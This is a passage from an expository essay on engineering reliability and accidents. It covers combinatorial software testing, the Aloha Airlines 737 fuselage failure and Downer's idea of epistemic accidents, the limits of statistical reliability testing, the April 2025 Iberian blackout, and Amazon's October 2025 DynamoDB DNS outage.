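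Small combinations also need far fewer tests than the table suggests, because one test covers many of them at once. Kuhn and his co-authors imagine a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. Testing every combination of all 20 would take 10²⁰ tests. There are about 48 million ways to set four of the inputs, but each test sets all 20 and so covers one setting for each of the 4,845 groups of four. About 20,000 carefully chosen tests would cover every setting of any four inputs.

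A simulation could apply the same method to a plan. If each of the 40 steps either works or fails, several dozen well-chosen runs might cover every pattern of success and failure in every group of four. But about half the steps would fail in a typical run, and the plan might stop at the first bad failure, before the effects of the others could be seen. The simulation would also include only the interactions its builders knew about. For example, operators trained on Babcock & Wilcox's simulator had learned the same mistake that its designers had made.

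The software failures also differ from Perrow's accidents in that several inputs combine to expose one defect, whereas in a system accident several failures combine with one another. In the altitude example, a single piece of bad code runs only when both conditions hold. Even if only a few inputs are needed to expose a software defect, a system accident may still involve many failures.

The reports may also be biased towards simple failures, since people are more likely to find and explain those. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail for the researchers to use. Kuhn and colleagues looked for signs of this bias by comparing products already in use with software under development. They expected the products in use to fail in more obscure ways, because testing should have removed the easy faults, but found no clear difference. That is reassuring, though it cannot rule out failures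 that nobody diagnosed.

Order and timing are a bigger obstacle. The researchers warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and cite the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which failed after a complicated series of events. Every plan is a sequence of events, so this warning applies to plans in general. They also cite tests for bugs in Remote Agent, a NASA program that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. These bugs were in the program itself rather than in the plans it produced. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of two important types of bug in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

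Despite these differences, the accidents described so far required few conditions. At Three Mile Island, the loss of feedwater, a stuck relief valve and the decision to cut the injection account for most of the damage. The fire over Thule needed foam cushions on a vent, a faulty heater and an open valve. Three conditions is well within the range that Kuhn and his co-authors found, which is a reason to check pairs and triples before larger groups. But checking every triple would have found the Thule fire only if somebody had first listed the cushions. Software testers can usually start with a list of the inputs a program accepts, while a planner has to guess what else will be present.

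## Airliner certification and Aloha Airlines Flight 243: what testing cannot show

A test covers only the conditions its designers think matter. Boeing tested the 737's fuselage by pressurizing a section of it 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it expected an aircraft to make, and found no major cracks. On 28 April 1988, part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines 737 tore off in the air. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than Boeing had planned for but only about 60 per cent of the number simulated in the test.

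The sociologist John Downer uses this accident to argue that Perrow identified only one kind of unavoidable accident. Others, he argues, come from a reasonable belief that happens to be wrong, and don't require an unlucky combination of faults.

### The flight and the joint

Flight 243 left Hilo for Honolulu at 13:25 with 95 people aboard. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the upper cabin behind the front door broke away. The escaping air swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the plane to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui. A passenger later said that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but had not told the crew.

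*Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, describes the fault. On early 737s, neighbouring panels of the metal skin overlapped by about three inches, with glue and three rows of rivets holding them together. The designers meant the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure. The glue came on a cloth that workers had to keep very cold until shortly before use. If water condensed in the joint, or the glue began to set too early, the bond was weak or missing. Moisture then seeped in and corroded the metal, loosening the joint further.

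Where the glue failed, the rivets carried the load. The holes for the rivet heads went all the way through the upper panel and left a sharp edge where stress concentrated. Fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading, started at many neighbouring rivets, a condition engineers call multiple site damage. Each crack was small and hard to see, but a row of them could suddenly join into one long crack.

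Searchers never found the missing piece of roof, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, had to work from the rest of the aircraft and its history. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) concludes that the failure most probably began along S-10L, a joint on the left side, where many cracks had linked up quickly.

### Why Boeing expected the damage to stay small

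Boeing had planned for cracks that inspectors might miss. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square. Boeing expected the straps to redirect a spreading crack so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out without endangering the aircraft. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, a limit based partly on the damage a broken engine blade might do. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage. The holes stayed shorter than 40 inches and the skin flapped open as predicted.

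But a single cut through sound metal is very different from a long row of small cracks. On the Aloha aircraft, a growing crack could run into metal that was already cracked, and some of the tear straps may have come unglued. No single crack would have taken the roof off, so this was a simple interaction failure within one joint.

Boeing also relied on the flaps when it drew up extra inspections for its ageing aircraft. It expected a crack to reveal itself safely by opening an obvious flap, so it left out the fuselage skin. Inspecting the skin might have found the cracks before the accident. According to the NTSB, other manufacturers did include the skin, so not every competent engineer would have made Boeing's choice.

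The NTSB thought the 150,000-cycle test had produced no fatigue cracks probably because the glue in the test section was good to begin with. The section was also new and stood in a dry laboratory, whereas the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years in warm, salty air. Engineers would have learned little about a badly glued joint in Hawaii by pressurizing the same section another 150,000 times.

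### Epistemic accidents

*Anatomy of a Disaster*, by Downer, named this kind of accident an "epistemic accident". It happens because a technical belief proves false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. He then published the argument as a journal article, *737-Cabriolet* (2011), and developed it into a book, *Rational Accidents* (2024).

The argument starts from what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is never identical to real use, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. The possible differences are endless, and testing those judgements requires further judgements. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives the example of a test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to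 fire them.

Downer gives another example in a later introduction to the idea. An engineered bacterium was expected to reduce the burning of waste and yield two valuable products, one of them fertilizer. Researchers in Oregon put the leftover sludge, which contained live bacteria, into soil with growing wheat. The plants died within two weeks because the bacterium had interacted with other organisms in the soil. The case shows that a false belief does not have to end in an accident if somebody thinks of the relevant test in time, but Downer claims that nobody can count on thinking of every such test.

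He contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's system accidents roughly as follows:

| | System accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Small failures combine unexpectedly | A reasonable technical belief is false |
| **Most likely in** | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| **Will it recur?** | Probably not in the same form | Probably, in other systems built on the same belief |
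| **What engineers learn** | Very little about the technology | How to correct the belief and the design |

In Perrow's terms, Flight 243 was a component failure accident, because one major part failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Perrow regarded such accidents as avoidable in principle. Downer thinks that is wrong whenever engineers misunderstood the part. A panel made of a new material is neither complex nor tightly coupled, but engineers may still be wrong about how it ages.

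The contrast is less clear than the table suggests. Downer says that Three Mile Island would probably not happen again even if the same plant ran for ten thousand years. That is true of the exact sequence of faults, but the crew at Davis-Besse had already made the same critical mistake because of the same false belief about the pressurizer. The industry also learned something useful from the accident. One accident can therefore involve both a surprising combination of failures and a widely shared false belief, and correcting the belief is often easier than preventing every combination.

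### Was the belief still reasonable by 1988?

Flight 243 is a debatable example of an epistemic accident, because there had been many warnings. Airlines first reported corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing stopped using the glued design two years later. In 1974 Boeing told airlines to check the joints for fatigue cracks, though nobody had yet found any in service. Aloha Airlines reported the first in 1984. It had also found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint, S-10L, on another of its 737s.

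In 1987 Boeing issued an alert asking airlines to inspect all the joints. The FAA required inspection of only the two joints labelled S-4, one on each side. An FAA employee later testified that statistics had shown cracks were more likely there, and that the agency had also considered how much work a full inspection would take. In October 1987, Boeing's continued testing of a rear section of a 737 produced cracks at multiple sites. This counts against Downer's statement that the aircraft performed in every test just as calculations had predicted.

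The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. Aloha scheduled its inspections by hours flown, but fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights, and this aircraft's flights had averaged only 24 minutes. The airline split its major structural inspection into 52 separate packages, so nobody assessed the aircraft as a whole. The inspector who found cracks in the S-4 joint on the right side had received two hours of formal training in the methods for finding them.

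In November 1987, Boeing examined Aloha's aircraft, then read the paperwork to find out why they were in such poor condition. It warned the airline about the state of its most heavily used 737s. An FAA team came in December and looked mainly at manuals and records, and none of its findings concerned structural maintenance. The FAA's regular inspector for Aloha, who was also responsible for nine other operators and seven repair stations, had no access to Boeing's findings.

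Downer replies that the warnings were clear only in hindsight. In the FAA's account, which partly supports him, many people knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand the implications. He also says that Aloha illustrates his argument but that the argument does not depend on it. If some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, then epistemic accidents must exist. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are.

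When Boeing designed the aircraft, it was probably reasonable to believe that the skin would flap open safely. By 1987 it was much less reasonable, because the tests supporting that belief depended on sound joints, and Boeing had known for years that many joints were not sound. The accident began with an honest mistake about how the fuselage would fail, followed by a failure to reconsider that mistake as evidence arrived.

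### The arithmetic of very low failure rates

Even a perfectly realistic test would have to last an impossibly long time to show that a failure is extremely rare. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

e^(−λ*t*)

A test without failures is therefore strong evidence against any failure rate that would make such a result unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent, the highest rate λ still compatible with *t* hours of failure-free testing satisfies e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/*t*. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound. After 3,000 hours without a failure, it is about one failure per thousand hours.

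Regulators want the most critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to run a system for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. Downer quotes a shorter figure of 114,000 years, or one billion hours, but a system that failed once per billion hours on average would have a 37 per cent chance of completing that test without a failure, and one that failed twice as often would have a 14 per cent chance.

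At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that it also applied to methods that extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as its developers fix faults. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguish between building a system that reliable and demonstrating its reliability, since an engineer might do the first without being able to do the second.

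Engineers try to avoid this problem with redundancy. If two parts each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the figure for each part, but about 300 million to support the figure for the pair directly. If 1 per cent of each part's failures had a cause that disabled both, however, the chance of losing both would be about one in a million, a hundred times higher. Ruling out such shared causes by testing would take about as long as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli argue that this also applies to separately written versions of the same program, which engineers cannot simply assume will fail independently.

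The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the test matches real use. Neither was true of the 737. The test section had better glue, and fatigue cracks grow with every flight, so an aircraft can become more dangerous over years of flying without an accident.

### How airliners became safe anyway

Downer notes in *Book Review* that commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. If tests cannot establish extreme reliability, it is puzzling that airliners achieve it and that regulators predict it so well.

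In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer argues that regulators depend much less on tests than their official procedures suggest. A new airliner closely resembles earlier ones, so the FAA in effect looks at how those performed, checks that the changes will do no harm, and expects the new one to perform similarly. Manufacturers help by changing designs slowly. They put composite materials and electronic flight controls in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both were expected to save a lot of fuel.

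Airliners also fly so much that rare faults eventually appear, and investigators study those faults closely. In January 1954 a Comet, an early British jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, and another did so in April. Investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows and caused cracks, which earlier pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. A lesson like this applies only to later aircraft built in much the same way, so frequent redesign would make much of what the industry had learned obsolete. Aircraft carrier crews also learned by practice, but manufacturers and airlines all over the world can learn from a single airline accident.

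After Aloha, the FAA required corrosion programmes and the replacement of the worst joints. New designs now need evidence from full-scale tests that widespread fatigue will not occur within their planned life. The industry had learned a great deal about fatigue, but it still caused unexpected failures. In October 2010, the year Downer wrote that there had never been another incident like Aloha, fatigue cracks opened the roof of an airliner, which made an emergency landing in Miami. Nobody on board was hurt. The Flight Safety Foundation describes several such ruptures, including this one.

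Nuclear power lacks these advantages. In 2011 the world had only about 400 working reactors, of many designs, and even reactors of the same type differ from site to site. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only about a tenth of those needed to prove regulators' reliability figures. Nuclear regulators therefore actually have to rely on tests and models.

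### Objections to Downer's account

Some scholars of engineering think Downer worries too much about the limits of knowledge. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers seek what is useful rather than what is true, and Edward Constant pointed out that most technology works most of the time. Downer answers that this is good enough for most products. The arithmetic supports his further point that one failure in a billion hours is a claim of near certainty, so even small doubts about a test matter.

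His evidence that slow design change explains airline safety is weaker. His main contrasting case is Concorde, a supersonic airliner with an unusual wing, new alloys and very high cruising altitudes. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which he says makes it roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. By that comparison, a conventional airliner would have about one fatal crash per 500,000 flights. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 50,000 flights is still about 10 per cent, so Concorde may have been unlucky. Its earlier clean record was also weak evidence of safety, because 24 years without a fatal accident before the crash in 2000 had shown only that the rate was probably below one in 17,000 flights.

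The same arithmetic limits what the successful aircraft prove. Downer says that the 737 made about 232 million flights during Concorde's years of service. If those flights averaged an hour and a half, they totaled about 350 million hours. Even if a system had never failed in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about nine per billion hours. Service experience provides far better evidence than any laboratory test, but the record of one type of aircraft cannot confirm that each of its systems meets the official target.

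Slow change is also hard to define. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as radical. Downer replies that this only shows how cautious the industry is. But if he can call any successful change modest, his theory has the same problem as Perrow's judgements about coupling, which can shift once the outcome is known. A fair test would have to rate each design's novelty before anyone knew its safety record.

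Decades of experience with a design also stop being a good guide to the next aircraft if the factory no longer builds it properly. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the blowout as a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error and finds it ominous for that reason.

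### A design or plan with no service record

Someone who approves a new plan has no fleet to learn from and may have only simulations. If the plan succeeds in 1,000 varied simulated runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, but only if the simulation is right about everything that matters. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulation contains a false assumption that would make the real plan fail, the risk is at least 5 per cent, and another million runs would not reduce it. The approver would do better to spend the time comparing the simulation with the real world, as Boeing did at Aloha when it looked at the aircraft before the paperwork.

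Records of similar work can help if the similarity is real. If an AI planner has produced a thousand successful delivery schedules, that is some reason to trust its next one, but much less reason to trust its plan for shutting down a chemical plant. The approver of another delivery schedule would still want to know what is new about it, such as a different supplier or a much tighter deadline. Carrying out a plan in stages can also create a small record before the most dangerous steps.

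It helps to write down what each test assumed. If Boeing's approval of the fuselage had stated that it depended on sound glue, the corrosion reports of 1970 would have been a clear reason to reopen that approval. Somebody would still have needed the authority to reopen it and the willingness to take aircraft out of service.

Downer advises studying what a reactor disaster would do as well as how likely it is. A US government study examined the consequences of a major reactor accident in 1957. After a 1975 study concluded that such accidents were extremely improbable, regulators largely stopped looking at the consequences. Evacuation plans came to assume that any leak would be small. When the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, the American regulator's models of how radioactive material would spread went no further than 50 miles. Operators often put several reactors on one site, where an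 accident at one can endanger the others. Governments can improve evacuation plans and space reactors further apart without first agreeing on the probability of a meltdown.

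## The Spain and Portugal blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds. Spain's power grid had run for decades, and Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren point out that its most serious earlier incidents, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, never ended in a total blackout.

The collapse fits neither theory well. The Berkeley researchers had picked out running a power grid as one of three highly reliable activities. Perrow had classed power grids as tightly coupled but linear, so people should at least have been able to understand what was going wrong.

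ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel's findings appear in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a grid. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage far above the intended level can damage equipment, so power plants have relays that disconnect ("trip") them when the voltage passes a set threshold.

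In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (MVAr). Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line does both, producing a roughly constant amount and absorbing an amount proportional to the square of the current. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage, while a heavily loaded one lowers it.

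Spanish operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they have to switch most of them by hand. Large conventional plants adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes, but Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage was.

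*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2 MVAr, for each megawatt it generates. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid loses about 100 MVAr of absorption and the voltage rises. A plant that trips because the voltage is too high therefore raises it further for its neighbours.

### The oscillations and the response to them

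Wind and solar plants were generating about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity that morning. The voltage began to swing noticeably at about 10:30. At one point it changed by some 45 kV in five minutes and large consumers disconnected, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI is an American research institute, and the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review.

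At 12:03 the power flows started to oscillate about 0.6 times a second and continued for five minutes. Bialek attributes this to faulty controls at a solar plant. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which Spain and Portugal swung against eastern Europe for three minutes.

The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for oscillations. They reconnected power lines, ten by Bialek's count, and reduced exports to France. The oscillations died down, but both measures raised the voltage. Each line then carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power. Operators cut the exports by turning down solar plants in the south, which then also absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

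Nothing looked alarming at that moment. The voltage had settled below 420 kV. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, every calculation that morning had shown the grid to be "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any one element. Like the component-by-component analysis that SINTEF describes, this test considers one failure at a time, so it can miss the effects of several failures combined.

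### Ninety seconds

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives most of the final sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
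| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

When the Granada transformer tripped, the main grid beside it was at only 417.9 kV, within even the stricter limit that other European countries use. EPRI thinks the voltage had probably risen too high on the transformer's other side. Transformers of this kind correct such differences automatically, but typically only after a delay of 10 to 60 seconds. Operators who watched only the main grid would have seen an acceptable reading, much as the crew at Three Mile Island did when the relief valve's light went out. The trip also removed 165 MVAr of absorption, which pushed the voltage up elsewhere.

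The grid's last defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation falls short. It worked as designed, but cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines. Bialek says this raised the voltage again and led to more trips, while EPRI says only that it may have made the overvoltage worse.

Both mainland grids lost all their load, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants failed, so operators had to re-energize those regions from neighbouring ones. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, after about 12 hours, and Spain's at about 04:00, after nearly 16. The automatic separation at the border protected the rest of Europe.

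### What the plans had assumed

Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, decides a day ahead which conventional plants must run to control the voltage. It scheduled ten for 28 April, three nuclear and seven gas-fired, according to Strategic Energy Europe's account of the Spanish government's investigation. One of them reported a fault the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. According to EPRI, this was one of only two such plants in the south-west, where the cascade later began, and its loss left fewer voltage-controlling plants than on any other day recorded in 2025.

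The schedule also depended on how well the remaining plants performed. Red Eléctrica (2025) says it always assumes every plant will meet its legal obligations. But a plant's service counted as adequate under the rule if the plant delivered the required reactive power in 75 per cent of the five-minute samples in each hour, and a plant that fell short paid no penalty. If nine plants each delivered exactly 75 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all nine would deliver at once only about 8 per cent of the time (0.75⁹). Real plants are not independent and many shortfalls may be small, but the schedule still depended on better performance than the rule guaranteed.

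The panel's findings, with some detail from EPRI and Digital Substation, show which arrangements met the rules:

| Arrangement | Did it meet the rules? |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants at a fixed power factor | Yes, Spanish rules required this |
| Running the main grid at up to 435 kV | Yes under a Spanish rule from 1998, although the European range stops at 420 kV |
| Measures against the oscillations | Yes, they followed the agreed protocol |
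| Load shedding and other automatic defences | Yes |
| Reactive power from conventional plants | Not always, since several missed even the 75 per cent standard |
| Overvoltage protection at power plants | Often not, and at least ten trips broke the requirements |
| Number of voltage-controlling plants | Unclear, because EPRI could not tell whether Red Eléctrica had met its own minimum |

Some plants had set their relays to trip below the required voltage, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike. Auditors could have found these settings, but they would also have approved the defence plan, which had no measures against a fast rise in voltage, and the fixed power factor, which helped to cause one. The voltage limits left almost no margin, because the grid could run at up to 435 kV while some plants only had to stay connected up to that same voltage and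 others up to 440 kV.

The official scale for grading incidents was a poor match for this one. In Spain the voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but a voltage violation must last more than 30 seconds to count on the scale, according to the part of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). The oscillations also met none of the scale's criteria.

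### The case for Perrow

The panel found many interacting factors rather than a single cause, and several of them match Perrow's marks of complexity. The measures that damped the oscillations also raised the voltage, so two control tasks worked against each other. Each trip helped cause the next. Operators could not see most of the rooftop solar units, many of which seem to have disconnected as the voltage rose. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow to stop the cascade in the last 38 seconds.

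Overvoltage relays protect individual plants, but together they can spread a disturbance across the grid. Albustami and Taha simulated a severe disturbance on each of three model grids, and the relays tripped 11, 4 and 17 plants. With the relays switched off, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the conditions for tripping. Removing the relays would not be sensible, since they exist to prevent damage, but the result supports Sagan's warning that reviewers should ask what a safeguard could set off.

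This suggests that the Spanish grid no longer belonged among Perrow's linear systems, though his classification may have been right when he wrote. Bialek explains that electronic converters run by software are replacing large spinning generators, and that the converters' many control loops can interact in ways engineers do not yet understand well. A grid can become more complex in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

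### The case against him

High voltage was a familiar problem in Spain, which EPRI says had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits in recent years. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltage rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 440 kV in the south-west, and some companies' equipment disconnected. On 24 April it fell just as fast. EPRI found no comprehensive public report on either event and could not tell what anyone had done about them.

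The remedies were also ordinary. EPRI says almost every other grid with a large share of renewables had stopped using fixed power factors ten to twenty years earlier. Portugal already required its wind and solar plants to help control the voltage. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, but that shows only that nobody had seen this kind of collapse before. Overvoltage caused a second such blackout in North Macedonia the following month.

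Albustami and Taha accept part of each reading, arguing that the exact path of the blackout would have been hard to predict but that its mechanism was visible in advance. To show this, they built a program that checks which events could start a cascade of trips. They tested it with 74 possible events on a 2,000-node model grid set up to reproduce the Iberian mechanism. The program flagged all 33 events that caused further trips in a full simulation, as well as the drop in renewable output that started the collapse, and needed less than four minutes of computing.

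That is good evidence that the interaction could be found, but the program needs data that operators may not have. When the researchers gave it only measurements from the main grid, in tests on four smaller model grids, it had too little information about 98 per cent of the plants and could not certify any event as safe. Faster analysis would have been of limited use to Red Eléctrica without the relay settings and the voltages inside the plants.

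A defender of high-reliability theory could say that an organization preoccupied with failure would have treated 22 April as an emergency. That is easier to say in hindsight because the grid had survived many earlier excursions, but the event was recent, severe and in the same region. The staff on duty were hardly complacent, though, and made more than a hundred manual switching operations that morning. EPRI warns that so many changes can make it harder for operators to keep track of the whole system. The staff's work could not replace the missing plant in the south-west or make the reactors switch in seconds.

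### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica blamed power plants that had tripped incorrectly or had not controlled the voltage as the rules required. EPRI's review for the generating companies emphasizes instead the plant that was not replaced, the operators' switching and Spain's reliance on a few conventional plants. The government's investigation found that Spain had enough plants able to control the voltage, but too few of them were available that day.

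These accounts are largely compatible, since a missing plant and an underperforming one both reduce the same reserve. The panel's simulations do not show which mattered more, because extra reactive power from either source would have helped. ENTSO-E says the panel's job was not to assign liability. The panel included an expert from Red Eléctrica but nobody from the generating companies.

Poor access to data made the dispute harder to resolve. The Spanish government reports that only one of the 67 companies and other bodies it consulted allowed its data to be published. The panel also could not determine the cause of some disconnections because data were missing, according to the trade publication pv magazine. In April 2026 Spain's competition and energy regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies.

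The blackout also added to an argument about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Wind and solar plants did make the voltage less stable, by following a Spanish requirement that other countries had dropped.

### Slack and complexity in the recommendations

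The panel made more than 20 recommendations, some of which add slack. Keeping Spain's main grid at or below 420 kV would leave at least 15 kV between normal operation and the point where plants may disconnect. Larger reserves of reactive power would absorb a sudden voltage rise, and limits on how fast plants change their output would give other equipment time to respond. Small solar units that can stay connected through a brief voltage spike would also loosen the coupling.

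The panel also recommends automatic controls, with reactors that switch themselves, renewable plants that respond to voltage, and defence plans that react to rapid voltage changes. Such controls can work against one another, and the first oscillation that day came from a plant's converters. Automation was also behind the other large cascade of 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB outage in October. But people cannot do these jobs in the seconds available, and the benefit could be large. When Albustami and Taha let the plants in their three simulated grids respond to voltage, the number of trips fell from 11 to 2, from 4 to 0, and from 17 to 1. The simulations cover only the interactions the researchers modelled, so operators would still be wise to introduce the new controls in stages.

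Checking relay settings and monitoring small solar units add little of either. They mainly make the existing system easier to understand, and some of that work could have begun before the blackout.

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. Since the day after the blackout, Red Eléctrica has run the grid in what it calls "reinforced operation", keeping more conventional plants on to control the voltage. This slack costs money every day. The Catalan engineers' association Enginyers Industrials de Catalunya warns in its *Informe final sobre l'apagada del 28 abril 2025 12.33 h* (2026) that economic criteria increasingly outweigh security in how Spain runs its grid.

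## Amazon's DynamoDB outage of October 2025: an automated planner and its plans

When Spain's grid collapsed, its operators were still switching most of their reactors by hand. Amazon had automated a comparable job for DynamoDB, its database service, and in October 2025 the automation cut the database off from its users. DynamoDB is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, and many other AWS services depend on it. The failure began in AWS's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day. *AWS down* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) reports that it disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, and cites Reuters as calling it the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

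In this system, one program wrote plans and three copies of another program carried them out. Both were conventional software following fixed rules, not AI planners. The case is still relevant to approving plans, because the trouble arose in carrying them out, and nothing suggests that any of the plans was faulty when the program wrote it.

### The Planner and the Enactors

Computers find one another on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which Jacobson (2025), in *What is DNS?*, compares to a phone book. A program looks up a name and gets back a numerical address. During the outage, DynamoDB's servers were running, but programs that looked up the name of its Northern Virginia service got back no address.

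DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. These records direct traffic to load balancers, which spread requests across the servers, and they have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or equipment fails. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained how this works in a December 2025 talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

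The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a text file that lists them and sets how much traffic each should get. A DNS Enactor then applies the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one group fails. They do not communicate with one another.

To install a plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of DNS records and then moves a single pointer from the old set to the new one. The old set stays for a while so an operator can undo a bad change by moving the pointer back. After finishing a plan, the Enactor cleans up by deleting much older sets, because otherwise the system might eventually run out of records.

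Two rules coordinated the Enactors. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It also had to hold a lock on each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) while changing it. If the lock was taken, the Enactor waited and tried again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but this system might be needed to restore DynamoDB and so could not depend on it. The team therefore used a DNS record as the lock.

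### How the address disappeared

Howard used made-up plan numbers to explain the failure. The table follows them, with the three Enactors labelled A, B and C.

| Step | What happens | Plan in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks that plan 110 is newer than the current plan, and it is | 109 |
| 2 | A repeatedly fails to get the lock while B and C install newer plans | 144 |
| 3 | B installs plan 145 and starts its clean-up | 145 |
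| 4 | A finally gets the lock and installs plan 110 | 110 |
| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |
| 6 | C tries to install plan 146 and fails | None |

In its summary, AWS had blamed "unusually high delays" in one Enactor, a phrase that Howard later called too ambiguous. Nothing in the Enactor had broken. Normally the three Enactors failed to get the lock about equally often, but this time one failed several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait.

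Its check was correct at step 1 but badly out of date by step 4. Programmers call this a time-of-check flaw, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result later, after the condition may have changed. The lock couldn't prevent this because it only stops two Enactors from changing an endpoint at the same moment, and A and B changed it one after the other, in the wrong order. The clean-up similarly assumed that an old plan was no longer in use.

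The designers accepted that an Enactor might occasionally install a slightly outdated plan, because another Enactor would soon replace it. They had not imagined that an Enactor might install a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

An Enactor sent its changes to Route 53 in a batch that either succeeded completely or changed nothing, and each batch first checked that the Enactor still held the lock. If the batch had also checked that the plan was still newer than the one in use, A's update would have failed harmlessly. A person's approval can become outdated in the same way if conditions change before anyone acts on it.

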